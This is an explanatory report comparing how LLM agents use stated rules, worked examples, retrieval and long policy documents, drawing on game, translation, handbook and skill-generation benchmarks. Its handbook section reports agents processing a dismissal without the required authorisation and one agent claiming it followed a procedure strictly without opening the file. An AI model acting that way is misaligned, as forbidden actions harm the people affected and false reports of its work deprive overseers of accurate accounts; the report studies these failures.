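The search produced 21 rules for the game. One covers the winning move. Under this rule, Alice earns the team its 100 points by moving right from the block just left of the treasure, provided that Bob is standing on the sky-blue block and both agents have already visited their earlier blocks.

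The rules omit the fact that the purple block opens a door. The agent can still work out the order of events, because the rules for reaching the yellow block require that Bob has already visited the purple one. The rules mostly describe the last step onto a coloured block, so the agent still has to find its own way there.

Seven of the 21 rules are almost useless. They describe an agent that is already on the purple or yellow block and stays there, for instance by standing still. Such a rule has perfect precision because it is always correct, but it does not help an agent reach the block, so high precision does not guarantee that a rule is worth including.

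The rules also use exact positions, such as two blocks down and nine to the left of the treasure. Zhang and colleagues show only one map, so the recorded games and the test games probably shared it. If the purple block were elsewhere, those rules would send Bob to the wrong place. The experiment shows that searched rules can capture one layout, but it does not show that they carry over to new ones.

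Further tests varied the search and the data. With 50 trials instead of 500, the program found 14 rules, all correct. With 1,000 trials it found 23, but accuracy fell to 91.3%, which matches 21 correct rules out of 23. When the recorded player followed the best strategy only 20% of the time, the program found 25 rules and accuracy was 80%. Zhang and colleagues did not report win rates with these other rule sets, so the effect of a few wrong rules on win rates is unknown.

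The researchers did test a weaker acting model, GPT-3.5. It never won without rules, even when asked to reason step by step. With rules from the search, its win rate was 0.45. That rate is impossible with 30 games, so this test probably used a different number of games, such as 20 with nine wins. The improvement still suggests that the acting model's ability affects how much it gains from rules.

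One of the zero results needs checking because the reward and margin for GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning (−0.83 and 0.66) are identical to those for GPT-4 with good and bad demonstrations. This may be a coincidence, or the same run may be listed under both names.

### The explanation for the failed rule sets

Zhang and colleagues explain the failure of the two model-written rule sets in a single sentence, which contains this argument:

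1. Both methods rely on a language model to summarise rules from the data.
2. To do so, the model has to understand long text.
3. It also needs more domain knowledge than RuAG does.
4. The resulting rules therefore "may not provide enough domain knowledge" for the acting model.

The argument also assumes that the agents lost because they lacked this knowledge. For demonstrations and retrieval, the researchers suggest only that language models may have trouble with long text. The preprint, *RuAG* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), gives the same game results and almost the same explanation. Neither version tests the explanation separately.

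The hand-written rules do offer some support for the conclusion. GPT-4 won 27 of 30 games with them, so it can use a rule set to play this game well. If the rest of the prompt was the same, the problem with the other two rule sets was most likely their content. This does not show why that content was inadequate, and the two reasons given in steps 2 and 3 are open to several objections.

### Was long text the problem?

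The original Hypotheses-to-Theories method works through one training question at a time, so the model does not have to summarise a long record. On another task, Zhang and colleagues attribute the method's poor result to extracting rules "document by document", which gives it too narrow a view. A method could suffer from too much text on one task and too little on another, but they do not report how much text the model read in the game.

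Length is an even weaker explanation for retrieval. A retrieved time step contains only one observation and the actions taken, so the added text is short unless the program retrieves many steps. A better explanation may be that the recorded moves were unreliable. If the recording program had a 30% chance of choosing each move at random, and only one of the five actions was best, about 24% of the recorded moves were wrong.

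Yet behaviour cloning learned from the same imperfect records and won 17 games. An agent that consistently copied the most common move in similar situations should have had some success too. GPT-4 may not have followed the examples, or the search may have found poor matches. Either fault could explain the zero wins, even if GPT-4 had no difficulty reading long text.

The demonstrations pose another problem for the explanation. If the good ones were complete winning games on the same map, they contained every move needed to win, and the agent failed to use knowledge that was in its prompt. A test with one demonstration instead of three would help show whether length was the obstacle. Demonstrations can help an agent in other settings, as they did when Gupta and colleagues gave GPT-4o a single example on AppWorld.

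### Did the methods have the same chance?

RuAG's prompt to the language model for choosing targets contained hints about the domain knowledge. It stated that yellow, purple and sky-blue blocks had different, unknown functions, and it gave the 10-point penalty as an example of a useful target. Zhang and colleagues did not publish the prompts for the two competing rule writers, so it is unclear whether those contained the same hints.

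RuAG could also count outcomes across all 1,000 games, far more than would fit in one prompt for a 2023 model. The comparison therefore varies the amount of evidence as well as how the rules are written. A fairer test would give a language model the same counts and ask it to write the rules, or restrict the search program to the few games the language model was given.

The contrast method lost an important part of its design, the cycle of testing each rule in new games. An offline version works from fixed records, so it cannot correct a bad rule this way.

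Even correct rules from this method may not be enough for a language model that chooses every move, as the original maze experiment showed. Srivastava and colleagues intended their method for tasks in which language can express only part of the strategy. In Alice & Bob, an agent with a correct rule about the sky-blue block would still have to find a route through the walls.

### What zero wins can hide

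The win rate doesn't measure partial success. A rule set that covered three of the four steps in the solution could score zero, just like an empty one. An agent that completes each of the four steps 40% of the time would win 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of its games, and would have a 46% chance of winning none of 30. Winning none of 30 games is compatible with a true win rate of up to about 10%.

The 30 games may also have varied little. The language models ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their output, so a method that failed once may have failed in much the same way every time.

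Average reward is not a valid basis for ranking the failed methods either, because an agent that stood still for all 50 steps would score 0, which is better than any of them. GPT-4 with nothing added scored best, at −0.08, so it hit a wall less than once per game. The agents with demonstrations hit walls seven or eight times per game, possibly because they were more confused or because they tried harder to reach the coloured blocks.

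If the margins are standard deviations, none of the agents using the losing methods ran into a removable wall. A single 10-point penalty for doing so in 30 games would have produced a margin of about 1.8, and the largest in the group is 0.66. This does not show how close the agents came to winning.

The records note which special blocks each agent has visited, so Zhang and colleagues could have reported how often Bob reached the purple block, how often Alice then reached the yellow one, and so on. Two rule sets that won no games could still differ greatly, for example if Bob reached the lever in 20 games with one and in none with the other.

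The researchers print the searched rules in full and report their number and precision, but they do neither for the two competing sets of summarised rules. Translating the summarised rules into conditions and scoring them on the same 1,000 games would show whether they were false, or true but incomplete. Printing them would let readers check whether they mentioned the lever. Without this evidence, the claim that the summarised rules lacked domain knowledge is an inference from the lost games.

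### What the game leaves untested

The method called RAG in this comparison retrieved pieces of past games, which makes it another way to choose demonstrations. Ferraz and colleagues similarly distinguish agents that retrieve experience to make better decisions from agents that search external knowledge sources. A refund agent that looks up page 31 belongs to the second group, which this experiment does not cover.

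The same limit applies to the rules. No document described how the game worked, so the rule writers had to infer hidden mechanics from recorded moves. Their failure is poor evidence that a model would omit a stated exception when summarising a written policy.

### The same methods on other tasks

On two other tasks, Zhang and colleagues obtained results that do separate the methods. In one, GPT-4 had to find relationships between people, places and organisations in 97 news documents. In the other, it had to detect abnormal sequences in a computer system's logs. The scores are F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$:

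| Knowledge in the prompt | Relationships | Abnormal logs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 60.1% |
| Demonstrations | 50.3% | 69.8% |
| Retrieved cases | 52.3% | 84.3% |
| Rules from propose and count | 52.6% | 58.7% |
| Searched rules | 60.4% | 92.6% |

On relationships, the model-written rules helped about as much as retrieved cases. They raised recall from 35.4% to 42.8%, while precision fell slightly. The same procedure had won no games, but it wrote useful rules for this task. On the logs, its rules did slightly worse than no added knowledge, while retrieved cases added 24 points. The ranking of the forms therefore depends on the task, which can't be seen from the identical zero scores in the game.

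The searched rules performed best on both tasks. One rule is that a head of government is also a citizen of the country, which let GPT-4 add a relationship that the document implied but did not state. Rules about logs are harder to guess from general knowledge because they concern combinations of numbered events, such as E11 followed by E28. That may explain why counting across many cases had a larger advantage on the log task.

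A fourth task, detecting abuse of customer accounts, included a control program that applied the searched rules without a language model. It scored 93.6%, compared with 96.0% for GPT-4 with the rules and 22.6% for GPT-4 alone. The rules therefore account for nearly all of the improvement over GPT-4 alone. The recall figures are consistent with a test containing 25 cases of abuse, of which the program found 22 and GPT-4 with the rules found 24. A similar control in Alice & Bob, with a program following the 21 rules wherever they applied, would show how much the language model contributed by navigating between the coloured blocks.

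### Evidence from newer models

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are 2023 models, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with current ones. A newer model might change the ranking by writing better rules from the same games, making better use of the demonstrations, or working out the coloured blocks without help.

In the closest later test, by Wang and colleagues, an agent wrote rules from its own games and received a reward only for winning. Besides improving in Minesweeper, the agent reached success rates of 84% in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and 97% in Frozen Lake, a navigation game. Unlike the offline rule writers in Alice & Bob, this agent kept playing and revised its rules every five games. The gains also include the effect of training its weights.

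*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) provides newer evidence on rules for teamwork. Gemma-4-31B played a cooperative survival game. The layout and the jobs requiring teamwork changed between episodes, so a rule could not rely on the position of a particular block. A guide to survival, crafting and roles raised the general progress score from 7.1% to 10.1%, but the coordination score stayed low. When the agents also received rules for joint actions and cues showing which targets needed them, coordination rose from 0.7% to 8.8%, while general progress fell back to 7.3%. The agents could talk to each other throughout, so communication alone had not been enough for them to discover when they needed to act together.

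## Stated rules against worked examples

In Alice & Bob, the agents had to get their knowledge from recorded moves because no document explained the game. A textbook usually contains both explanations and examples, so researchers can remove either and measure the effect on the model's performance.

### A grammar book in two parts

About 130 people in eastern Indonesia speak Kalamang, which is almost absent from language models' training data. Results from an earlier benchmark, Machine Translation from One Book, suggested that a model could learn to translate between Kalamang and English with a 500-page grammar book of the language in its prompt. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) asked which part of the book made this possible.

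They separated the book's example sentences, about 18,000 tokens with their translations, from its explanations, about 81,000 tokens. One explanation covers the ending that turns "village" into "villager", and its example is a Kalamang sentence meaning "He gathered the village people". Under each sentence, a gloss labels every part of every word with its meaning or grammatical role. Gemini 1.5 Flash then translated 100 test sentences with different parts of the book in its prompt.

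The researchers scored the translations with CHRF++, which runs from 0 to 100. A program cuts the model's translation and a reference translation into short runs of letters and words. Precision $P$ is the share of the model's runs that also occur in the reference, and recall $R$ is the share of the reference's runs that the model produced. In its standard form, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHRF}{+}{+} = 100 \times \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

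which gives recall more weight. A translation with $P$ = 0.4 and $R$ = 0.3 scores 31.6, while one with the values reversed scores 37.5. Small gaps mean little. On a closely related score, two systems must differ by about three points before more than 90% of people agree on which is better.

| In the prompt | Tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English | Kalamang test words covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
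| Nothing from the book | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 | 0% |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 | 35.0% |
| Example sentences only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 | 41.4% |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 | 45.7% |
| Sentences retrieved for each word | 850 | 38.9 | 33.4 | 46.3% |

For translation into Kalamang, the sentences alone beat the explanations alone by 8.2 points, and for translation into English by 7.2, with less than a quarter of the text. Adding the explanations to the sentences improved translation into Kalamang by a further 3.6 points but did not improve translation into English.

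Aycock and colleagues attribute those 3.6 points to vocabulary. The last column of the table gives the share of distinct words in the reference translations that also appear in the prompt. Across 17 different prompts, this share alone accounted for 84% of the variation in scores for translation into Kalamang. But the published figures imply a gain of about 0.37 points for each percentage point increase in the share, so the whole book's additional words would explain about 1.6 of the 3.6 points. The remaining two points are well within the scatter, since scores typically differed from the fitted line by about four points. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that the explanations helped, but it does not rule out a small benefit.

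Nor is vocabulary the only thing the examples supplied. Given its coverage, the explanations-only prompt should have scored about 27, and it scored 22.6.

Glosses are one kind of grammatical information that does seem to have helped. Without glosses on the example sentences, the score for translation into Kalamang was 26.6. With glosses, it was 33.7, within a point of the score with the whole book. The glossed version also split words into their parts, which may account for some of the gain. Glosses made no difference to translation into English. Still, short labels on the words in examples appear to have been more useful than pages of prose about the same endings.

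The pattern was similar for Guarani, in which the model already had slight ability. The whole book lowered the score for translation into Guarani from 26.6 to 22.2, while the sentences alone left it at 25.8. For Nepali, no form of the book changed the score much.

### Tasks on which grammar helped

Translation may be a poor test of grammatical knowledge, so Aycock and colleagues added two tasks that depend more directly on grammar. In one, the model had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a copy with its words in the wrong order. In the other, it had to write the gloss for a sentence.

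The book's explanations did not beat its examples on either task. On glosses, the model labelled 45.4% of word parts correctly with the example sentences, 40.1% with the whole book and 21.0% with the explanations alone. Grammatical information helped more when the researchers presented it as a list of features from a database, such as whether Kalamang has a definite article, each with its value and a description. Adding this list to the example sentences raised accuracy by up to three points on word order and by 0.7 points on glosses, though the gain on glosses is too small to be meaningful on a test of 447 words.

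The list took 68,000 tokens, so brevity cannot explain its advantage over the book's prose. A more likely reason is that each entry gives a definite answer to one question, whereas the book discusses the language for other linguists. The researchers also suggest that sentence pairs resemble the data companies use to train models to follow instructions, and that a grammar book does not.

### Newer models and exact rules

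Gemini 1.5 Flash is a small model from 2024. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, gave newer models a grammar with no example translations at all. They invented pairs of languages and defined each pair by rules such as

$$\mathrm{VP} \rightarrow \langle\, \mathrm{VB}\ \mathrm{NP},\ \ \mathrm{NP}\ \mathrm{VB} \,\rangle$$

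This rule puts the verb (VB) before its object (NP) in the first language and after it in the second. Together with rules that pair English words with Japanese ones, it turns "I open the box" into "watashi wa hako wo akemasu". The rules determine the right answer, so a program can check for an exact match.

GPT-5 was almost always right with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew towards several thousand rules, and also fell for sentences longer than 20 words. A change in word order between the two languages made almost no difference, so the model could apply a general reordering rule. Most errors concerned single words. The models picked the wrong word from the list, made one up or left the original word untranslated.

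Petty and colleagues conclude, contrary to Aycock and colleagues, that models can translate a language using a description of it. The two findings are compatible, because Petty and colleagues used a stronger model and rules that left nothing unstated. This is encouraging for the shop, provided that someone writes its forty rules as exactly, because forty rules would be a very small grammar.

With real languages, the evidence for explanations is still weak. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) tested whether better selection of grammar excerpts would help with Manchu. A program analysed each sentence and retrieved only the excerpts for the features it contained. Detailed excerpts improved the translations slightly, and the book's examples added a little more. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) cites later work in which grammatical information again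 did not improve translation, and prompting the model to reason step by step made the results worse.

### A short manual and a short demonstration

*TextAtari* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared stated rules with worked examples in 23 Atari video games. A program described the state of the game in words, and a language model chose each move. The three models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama3.1-8B, had seven to eight billion parameters each.

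GPT-4 produced the rules by summarising each game's manual in at most 300 tokens. To make the demonstration, the researchers trained a separate program to play at least as well as an average person. They then recorded one game and kept every tenth state and action, up to 400 tokens. The agents played for up to 1,000 steps with five random seeds.

The paper compares the manual with the demonstration game by game, for every model and prompting style, and concludes that no single approach was best across all games. Manuals and demonstrations more than doubled scores on average, but from a very low base. In over 90% of scenarios, the agents scored less than a tenth of what people achieve, so a doubling could mean a rise from 3% to 6% of the human score.

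Both forms were cut so short that a draw is weak evidence about either. If one state and action took 40 tokens, the demonstration would hold ten moves from the first hundred steps, no two of them consecutive. It would omit the sequence of actions, usually the main thing a demonstration provides. The manual had to provide information beyond the prompt, which already stated the game's goal and the legal moves. Li and colleagues did not test the full manual, so their results cannot show whether the summary left out anything the agent needed.

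### The same runs as trajectories and as rules

A manual and a recorded game contain different information, so the comparison is fairer when a model writes the rules from the same trajectories that would otherwise serve as demonstrations.

*Memp* (2025) stored successful trajectories in full, as short scripts a model wrote from them, or as both. All three versions outperformed an agent without memory on travel planning and ALFWorld's household tasks, and storing both worked best. ExpeL's agents also did best with both rules and retrieved attempts.

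*Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) also plotted success against the number of prompt tokens used, comparing full trajectories with heuristics, which are short lessons that a model drew from the same attempts. Heuristics did better for any number of past attempts. The gain was 5.5% on Execution tasks with about 20 attempts in the prompt, and 23.8% on Search tasks with 40. At 40 attempts, however, the full trajectories were approaching the length at which the model's performance begins to decline. Part of the larger gap is therefore due to prompt length and might shrink with a model that handles long prompts better.

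*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) casts doubt on whether agents make much use of such lessons. The study altered the stored experience of several agents, including ExpeL, and measured the effect. Emptying the trajectories or replacing them with irrelevant ones severely lowered performance on most tasks. Altering the condensed lessons often changed almost nothing, and had only a mild effect even when the agent had no trajectories. This conflicts with the findings of Zhu and colleagues, whose model did far worse when its rules had random conclusions. One difference is that their arithmetic rules determined the answer, while replacing a general lesson such as "check your work" with another can leave the agent's next action unchanged.

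The rules in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) were more specific, and the agent did better with more of them. The IBM researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2 write one to three lessons after each of 147 practice tasks on AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps. They then condensed the 290 lessons in two ways. Asking the model for a small set of highly relevant rules produced twelve, while having it merge only lessons that gave the same instruction left 191. The agent completed 79.8% of test tasks with no rules, 82.7% with the twelve and 89.3% with all 191. The difference between the two sets of rules is eleven tasks, and the researchers treat differences of fewer than about five as noise. Of the 191 rules, 144 each came from a single lesson, and a request for the most relevant rules tends to remove such details.

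A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, did better with a selection of rules than with the full set. It completed 39.9% of tasks without rules, 51.2% with all 199 of its own and 55.4% with about 29 chosen for each task. For DeepSeek, the full set of 191 rules also raised token use by 78%.

One of these rules failed in a way that a demonstration might have prevented. The rule was to keep requesting pages of results until a page contained fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the app returned five items per page by default. The first page had five items, so the agent took it for the last and stopped. The rule had been drawn from many separate attempts, and it was correct for anyone who knew the limit. Jayaram and colleagues reworded it by hand so that the agent sets the limit itself and continues until a page is empty. A recorded run would have shown the actual request and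 the five items it returned.

### Many examples on one sheet

Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025), in *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, condensed examples for question answering, where no tools or actions complicate the comparison. GPT-4.1 read 100 or 150 solved questions and wrote one sheet of advice. At test time it received the sheet and two of the solved questions, which were there only to show the format of an answer. The researchers chose eight reasoning tasks on which a long list of examples beat a short one by more than a point, so that there was something to preserve. The averages were:

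| In the prompt | Accuracy | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Eight examples | 87.1% | 2,334 |
| The eight most similar examples | 89.1% | 2,294 |
| Cheat sheet and two examples | 90.0% | 2,036 |
| All 100 or 150 examples | 91.0% | 42,461 |

The sheet kept about three quarters of the full list of examples' advantage at a twentieth of the length. Its lead over retrieved examples is too small to show which is better. On one task, even with a discount for cached text, input for the whole test cost $1.20 with the full list and less than seven cents with the sheet.

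The prompt used to write the sheet may have contributed. Honda and colleagues told the model to leave out whatever was easy for it and to include only specific, detailed points about the hard cases. ExpeL prompted its model for concise, generally applicable rules. When Honda and colleagues asked for a thorough textbook instead of the sheet, accuracy was slightly lower, at 88.9%.

On a task about pronouns, the model consistently did worse with the cheat sheet than with the full list of 150 examples. It had to say whom a pronoun referred to, or answer "ambiguous" if the sentence left this unclear. If a sentence mentioned meeting a director at "their office", the model tended to decide that the office was the director's, because that is more likely in life. The cheat sheet had encouraged this with its advice to use world knowledge. When the researchers replaced that advice with an instruction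 against it, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 89.7%. The list would be harder to repair, because it is not clear which examples misled the model.

Honda and colleagues suspect that models find it especially hard to infer rules that override common sense. They expect this to matter little in practice because few real tasks require ignoring common sense. The shop's store-credit rule is a counterexample, and a model that summarised past cases could easily treat the refurbished items as noise.

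### What each form supplies

Examples work better than rules when the agent has to reproduce something that is tedious or impossible to describe in full. The Kalamang sentences supplied words and showed how they fit together, and Honda and colleagues' two solved questions showed the answer format. A recorded run can also include details that nobody thought to mention, such as a page size.

Rules have the advantage when the right action depends on a condition that few examples meet. Suppose two in every hundred of the shop's past requests concern faulty refurbished goods. The chance that $k$ randomly chosen examples include at least one is

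$$1 - 0.98^{k}$$

or 15% for eight examples and 95% for 150. Similarity search could find such a case sooner, but only once the agent knows that the item is refurbished and faulty. A single sentence from page 31 covers the case every time, at any price and for any product, including ones the shop has never taken back.

The rule and the example also each supply information that the other lacks. The rule identifies which facts in the headphones case decided the outcome, and the demonstration shows when to ask about faults, which the rule doesn't specify. The shop could therefore put the sentence from page 31 in the prompt with one recorded return of a faulty refurbished item, in which the agent asks about the fault, offers the choice and carries out the customer's decision.

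## What is lost when a long document becomes a short rule set

The sentence from page 31 can help the shop's agent only if the rule writer kept it. Zhang and colleagues blamed missing knowledge for the failure of the summarised rules in Alice & Bob, but they did not measure what the rules had left out. A theorem proves a limit on what a rule set can contain, and several 2026 experiments indicate how much models miss in practice, both when they write rules and when they read the full text.

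### The loss argument

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For the right action $A$ and a document $D$, it is

$$I(A;D) = H(A) - H(A \mid D)$$

where $H(A)$ is the uncertainty about the right action before reading the document and $H(A \mid D)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose half of all electronics shops refund working refurbished laptops and the other half give store credit. Someone who knows nothing more about this shop faces an uncertainty of one bit, as with a coin toss. Page 31 settles the question, so for this request $I(A;D)$ is one bit.

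Now a writer turns the policy into a rule set $R$, using nothing but $D$. Mutual information obeys a chain rule, which gives two ways to write what the document and the rules reveal together:

$$I(A;D) + I(A;R \mid D) = I(A;R) + I(A;D \mid R)$$

The rules come entirely from the document, so they reveal nothing more to someone who has it, and $I(A;R \mid D) = 0$. The last term cannot be negative. It follows that

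$$I(A;R) \le I(A;D)$$

The data-processing inequality implies that rewriting a document cannot add information about the right action. The loss is $I(A;D \mid R)$, the information about the right action $A$ that someone who had read only the rules $R$ could still gain from the document $D$.

If a writer condenses the policies of both kinds of shop to "Refund all returns made within 30 days", the two rule sets are identical and the whole bit of information is lost. Keeping the sentence about refurbished goods preserves everything relevant to this request, whatever else the rules omit. Under the theorem, a short rule set can therefore be as good as the document for a perfect reader, but never better.

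The amount of information in a rule set also doesn't show whether the rules are right. If a rule set reversed every instruction in the policy, an agent that followed it would get every request wrong. The rule set would still contain as much information as the correct version, since a reader who knew of the reversal could undo it.

A task that depends on several conditions is more likely to lose at least one of them when a document is condensed into rules. If each condition survives with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $k$ survive with probability $p^k$. With $p = 0.9$ and $k = 5$, that is 0.59. To keep all five conditions for 90% of such tasks, each would have to survive with probability 0.98. Real losses tend to cluster, because a writer that skips a page loses every condition on it. The losses then fall on fewer tasks, so with $p = 0.9$ the true figure would probably be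 between 0.59 and 0.9.

### Why a shorter text can still work better

The acting model is not a perfect reader. Suppose it applies each condition correctly with probability $a$ when it has the full policy, and with probability $b$ when the condition is in a short rule set. If a lost condition always leads to a mistake, the rule set gives better results when

$$pb > a$$

If $p = 0.9$, $b = 0.98$ and $a = 0.85$, the agent completes 53% of five-condition tasks with the rules and 44% with the full policy, even though the rules omit a tenth of the conditions. A better reader, with $a = 0.95$, would complete 77% with the full policy and still 53% with the rules.

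The writer may also use knowledge from outside the document. A model that knows consumer law could add that buyers of faulty goods may have legal rights the policy doesn't mention. Because the rules then depend on this knowledge too, the inequality no longer limits them to what the document contains. If the same model writes the rules and acts on them, it already had this knowledge, but it might not have recalled it during a refund conversation. The writer's mistaken beliefs can enter the rules in the same way.

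Whether the shop should summarise its policy depends on how well models use the full text and how much of it they keep when they condense it. Knowing that a summary loses information is not enough to settle the question.

### How well models read long material

Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, gave agents the same kinds of task in ever larger environments. In one task, an agent collects the details of final exams from course pages and emails and lists them in a spreadsheet. The researchers added courses, messages and distractions until the material reached a set length. They ran 15 tasks in five versions at each length, and measured the share that agents completed:

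| Model | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 70.7% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |

Claude's last figure is partly due to its 200,000-token context window, which forced the program to cut the oldest text. GPT-5.2 had a 400,000-token window and still declined steeply. Some of the decline may reflect extra work rather than harder reading, because more courses can mean more exams to list. But Zeng and colleagues also found errors that were rare in short runs. Agents forgot earlier instructions, altered facts as they copied them and stopped exploring before they had seen everything.

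The complexity of the task matters as well as the length of the document. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that several leading models did well on its easier tasks at 128,000 tokens, but that all of them did much worse as the tasks became more complex.

CL-bench, which tests models on unfamiliar knowledge, has much shorter contexts. GPT-5.1 led it in February 2026 with 23.7%. A model passes a task only if it meets every requirement on an expert's list, which has 16.6 items on average. In one task, a user requests an urgent drone delivery of hazardous goods and tells the model to skip the safety checks by using a function that does not exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function, but its alternative plan left out the mandatory airspace request described in the manual and did not fill in the drone's number or destination.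 Its response met two of the four requirements.

Dou and colleagues found that models with higher scores ignored the context less often but misapplied it about as often as weaker models. Results also varied by type of knowledge. Models solved only 11.8% of tasks in which they had to infer a law from data or work within a simulation, about six percentage points less than on tasks with stated knowledge. GPT-5.1 solved over 40% of tasks based on legal and regulatory texts, which resemble reference manuals and are the group closest to a returns policy.

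### What models miss in the full text

*ContextGuard* (2026) notes that a model can follow the main line of reasoning on CL-bench and still fail by missing a few scattered requirements. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (July 2026) found that GPT-5.1 at medium effort met 76.0% of all requirements but passed only 22.6% of tasks. With an average of 16.6 requirements per task, independent errors would have produced a pass rate of only about 1% (0.76 to the power of 16.6). Errors therefore evidently cluster by task, and losses in a rule set probably do too.

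The study divides the requirements into content (the facts an answer states) and specifications (local rules about its form, order or procedure). For example, a manual for monitoring events may require an exact warning label whenever an event number is missing. A model that flags the missing number in its own words meets the content requirement but breaks the specification. Specifications made up 55.4% of the requirements and content 22.6%, and the rest were ambiguous. Only 23.3% of the specifications could be inferred from the user's request, but 95.5% could be traced to the supplied text.

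When GPT-5.1 failed a task by a single requirement, that requirement was a specification 75.3% of the time. The study concludes that models have particular trouble acquiring specifications, but its figures only partly support this. GPT-5.1 met specifications slightly more often than content requirements (76.7% against 73.4%), so specifications seem to account for most of these failures mainly because there are so many of them.

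The study's remedy has the model write out the requirements before it answers. The full text stays in the prompt throughout:

| Added to the full text | Tasks passed by GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.6% |
| A list written for a different task | 19.8% |
| A generic list | 23.8% |
| A list for this task, written without example lists | 25.0% |
| A list for this task, written after seeing example lists | 26.1% |
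| The same list, plus a check and a repair of the answer | 28.1% |

This is good evidence for the reply to the loss argument. A list that a model writes from the text and the request contains no new information about the right answer, yet it improved the results, so it must have made the existing information easier to use. Writing the list after a first draft and then repairing the draft helped much less, at 23.7%.

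The lists would have been poor replacements for the text, though. They fully covered 60.8% of the experts' requirements and partly covered another 33.4%, so without the text, nearly two fifths of the requirements would have been incomplete or missing. The model also wrote them for a known task, whereas the author of a general rule set doesn't know the task in advance.

GPT-5.1 had listed, at least in part, 83% of the requirements it still failed after the check and repair, but had not carried them out. Better lists alone would therefore not fix most of the remaining failures.

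### Company handbooks and current models

Agents have the same trouble with company policies. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on office work governed by handbooks of 20 to 124 pages, in fields such as finance, insurance and personnel. Each of the 65 tasks has its own version of a handbook, with different thresholds and people in authority, so a model cannot rely on a policy it remembers. An attempt passes only if the agent does everything required and nothing forbidden.

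Claude Fable 5 led this test in July 2026 with 36.2%. Claude Opus 5.5 now leads it with 52.3%, according to Surge AI's *DAYJOB* leaderboards. The ten models originally tested on CL-bench are also out of date, and their successors may read its contexts considerably better.

Some of the failures in July had little to do with finding the rule:

- A handbook required written authorisation from one of two named people before anyone could be dismissed. A vice-president who was neither of them emailed an order to dismiss an employee. GPT-5.5 looked for the authorisation, found none and processed the dismissal anyway.
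- Another handbook required a manager's approval for certain items over $5,000. The analyst responsible for a $7,500 expense had approved it himself. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up who had posted the approval, then confused the analyst with the company's financial controller and cleared the item.
- A third set a six-month limit on laboratory results. The result in one case was a day too old, as its file name showed. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the case without opening the file and reported that it had followed the procedure strictly.

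A shorter handbook might have made the six-month limit more prominent. It probably would not have changed the dismissal, because the model had already checked the right condition and then acted against the result. Panavas and colleagues recommend enforcing such rules with ordinary programs that block forbidden actions. They measured how far agents fall short with the full handbook but did not test whether a shortened one would help.

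### Six kinds of loss

A rule set can go wrong in several ways that a count of missing sentences would not capture. These examples all start from a correct returns policy:

| Kind of loss | What the policy states | What the rule set states | A resulting mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped exception | Refurbished items earn store credit, unless they arrived faulty | Refurbished items earn store credit | The buyer of a faulty laptop cannot choose a refund |
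| Blurred threshold | Returns within 30 days of delivery | Returns of recent purchases | A cable earns a refund after 45 days |
| Vague trigger | The item is refurbished and works | The item is not a standard product | A new laptop in a rare colour earns store credit |
| Merged cases | Store credit if it works, the customer's choice if it is faulty | Offer store credit or a refund for refurbished items | A working refurbished laptop earns a refund |
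| Invented rule | No limit on price | Refunds over $300 need a manager's approval | The refund for a new $400 laptop is late |
| Choice made too early | Credit for a returned gift goes to the person who received it | Nothing, because the writer expected few gifts | The credit goes to the buyer |

Blurred thresholds may be the hardest loss to notice. A rule that says "recent purchases" instead of giving the exact time limit still produces the right answer for most returns. It fails only on requests near the limit, and a test set may not contain any. Vague triggers cause trouble on many more requests, and they were the main problem when Sun and colleagues left out the step that makes conditions checkable.

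An invented rule can do harm even if the writer kept every sentence of the shop's policy, because the agent cannot tell that the shop never made it. Comparing each rule with the policy can catch invented rules.

The choice about gifts is different because the writer made no factual error. A short rule set has to leave something out, and the writer has to guess what future requests will need. Retrieval avoids this guess by selecting text after each request arrives, but it can only find the gift rule if the rule is still in the store.

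### SkillGenBench

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, tested directly whether models can condense a source into instructions that help an agent. In their benchmark, SkillGenBench, a writer reads a long document or a code repository and produces a skill. The acting model, always MiniMax-M2.5, then attempts a task with it. The researchers combined five writing methods with six writer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts passed. Averaged over the six writers, the results were:

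| Method | How it produces the skill | Document tasks | Repository tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | | 23.4% | 13.8% |
| Naive Prompt | writes it in one pass | 21.9% | 12.2% |
| EvoSkill | also reads records of attempts made without a skill | 23.2% | 10.8% |
| SkillNet | uses a toolkit for creating skills | 21.4% | 12.5% |
| SkillCreator | drafts, evaluates and revises | 22.9% | 12.2% |
| SkillSeekers | extracts and packages material from the source | 25.0% | 14.4% |

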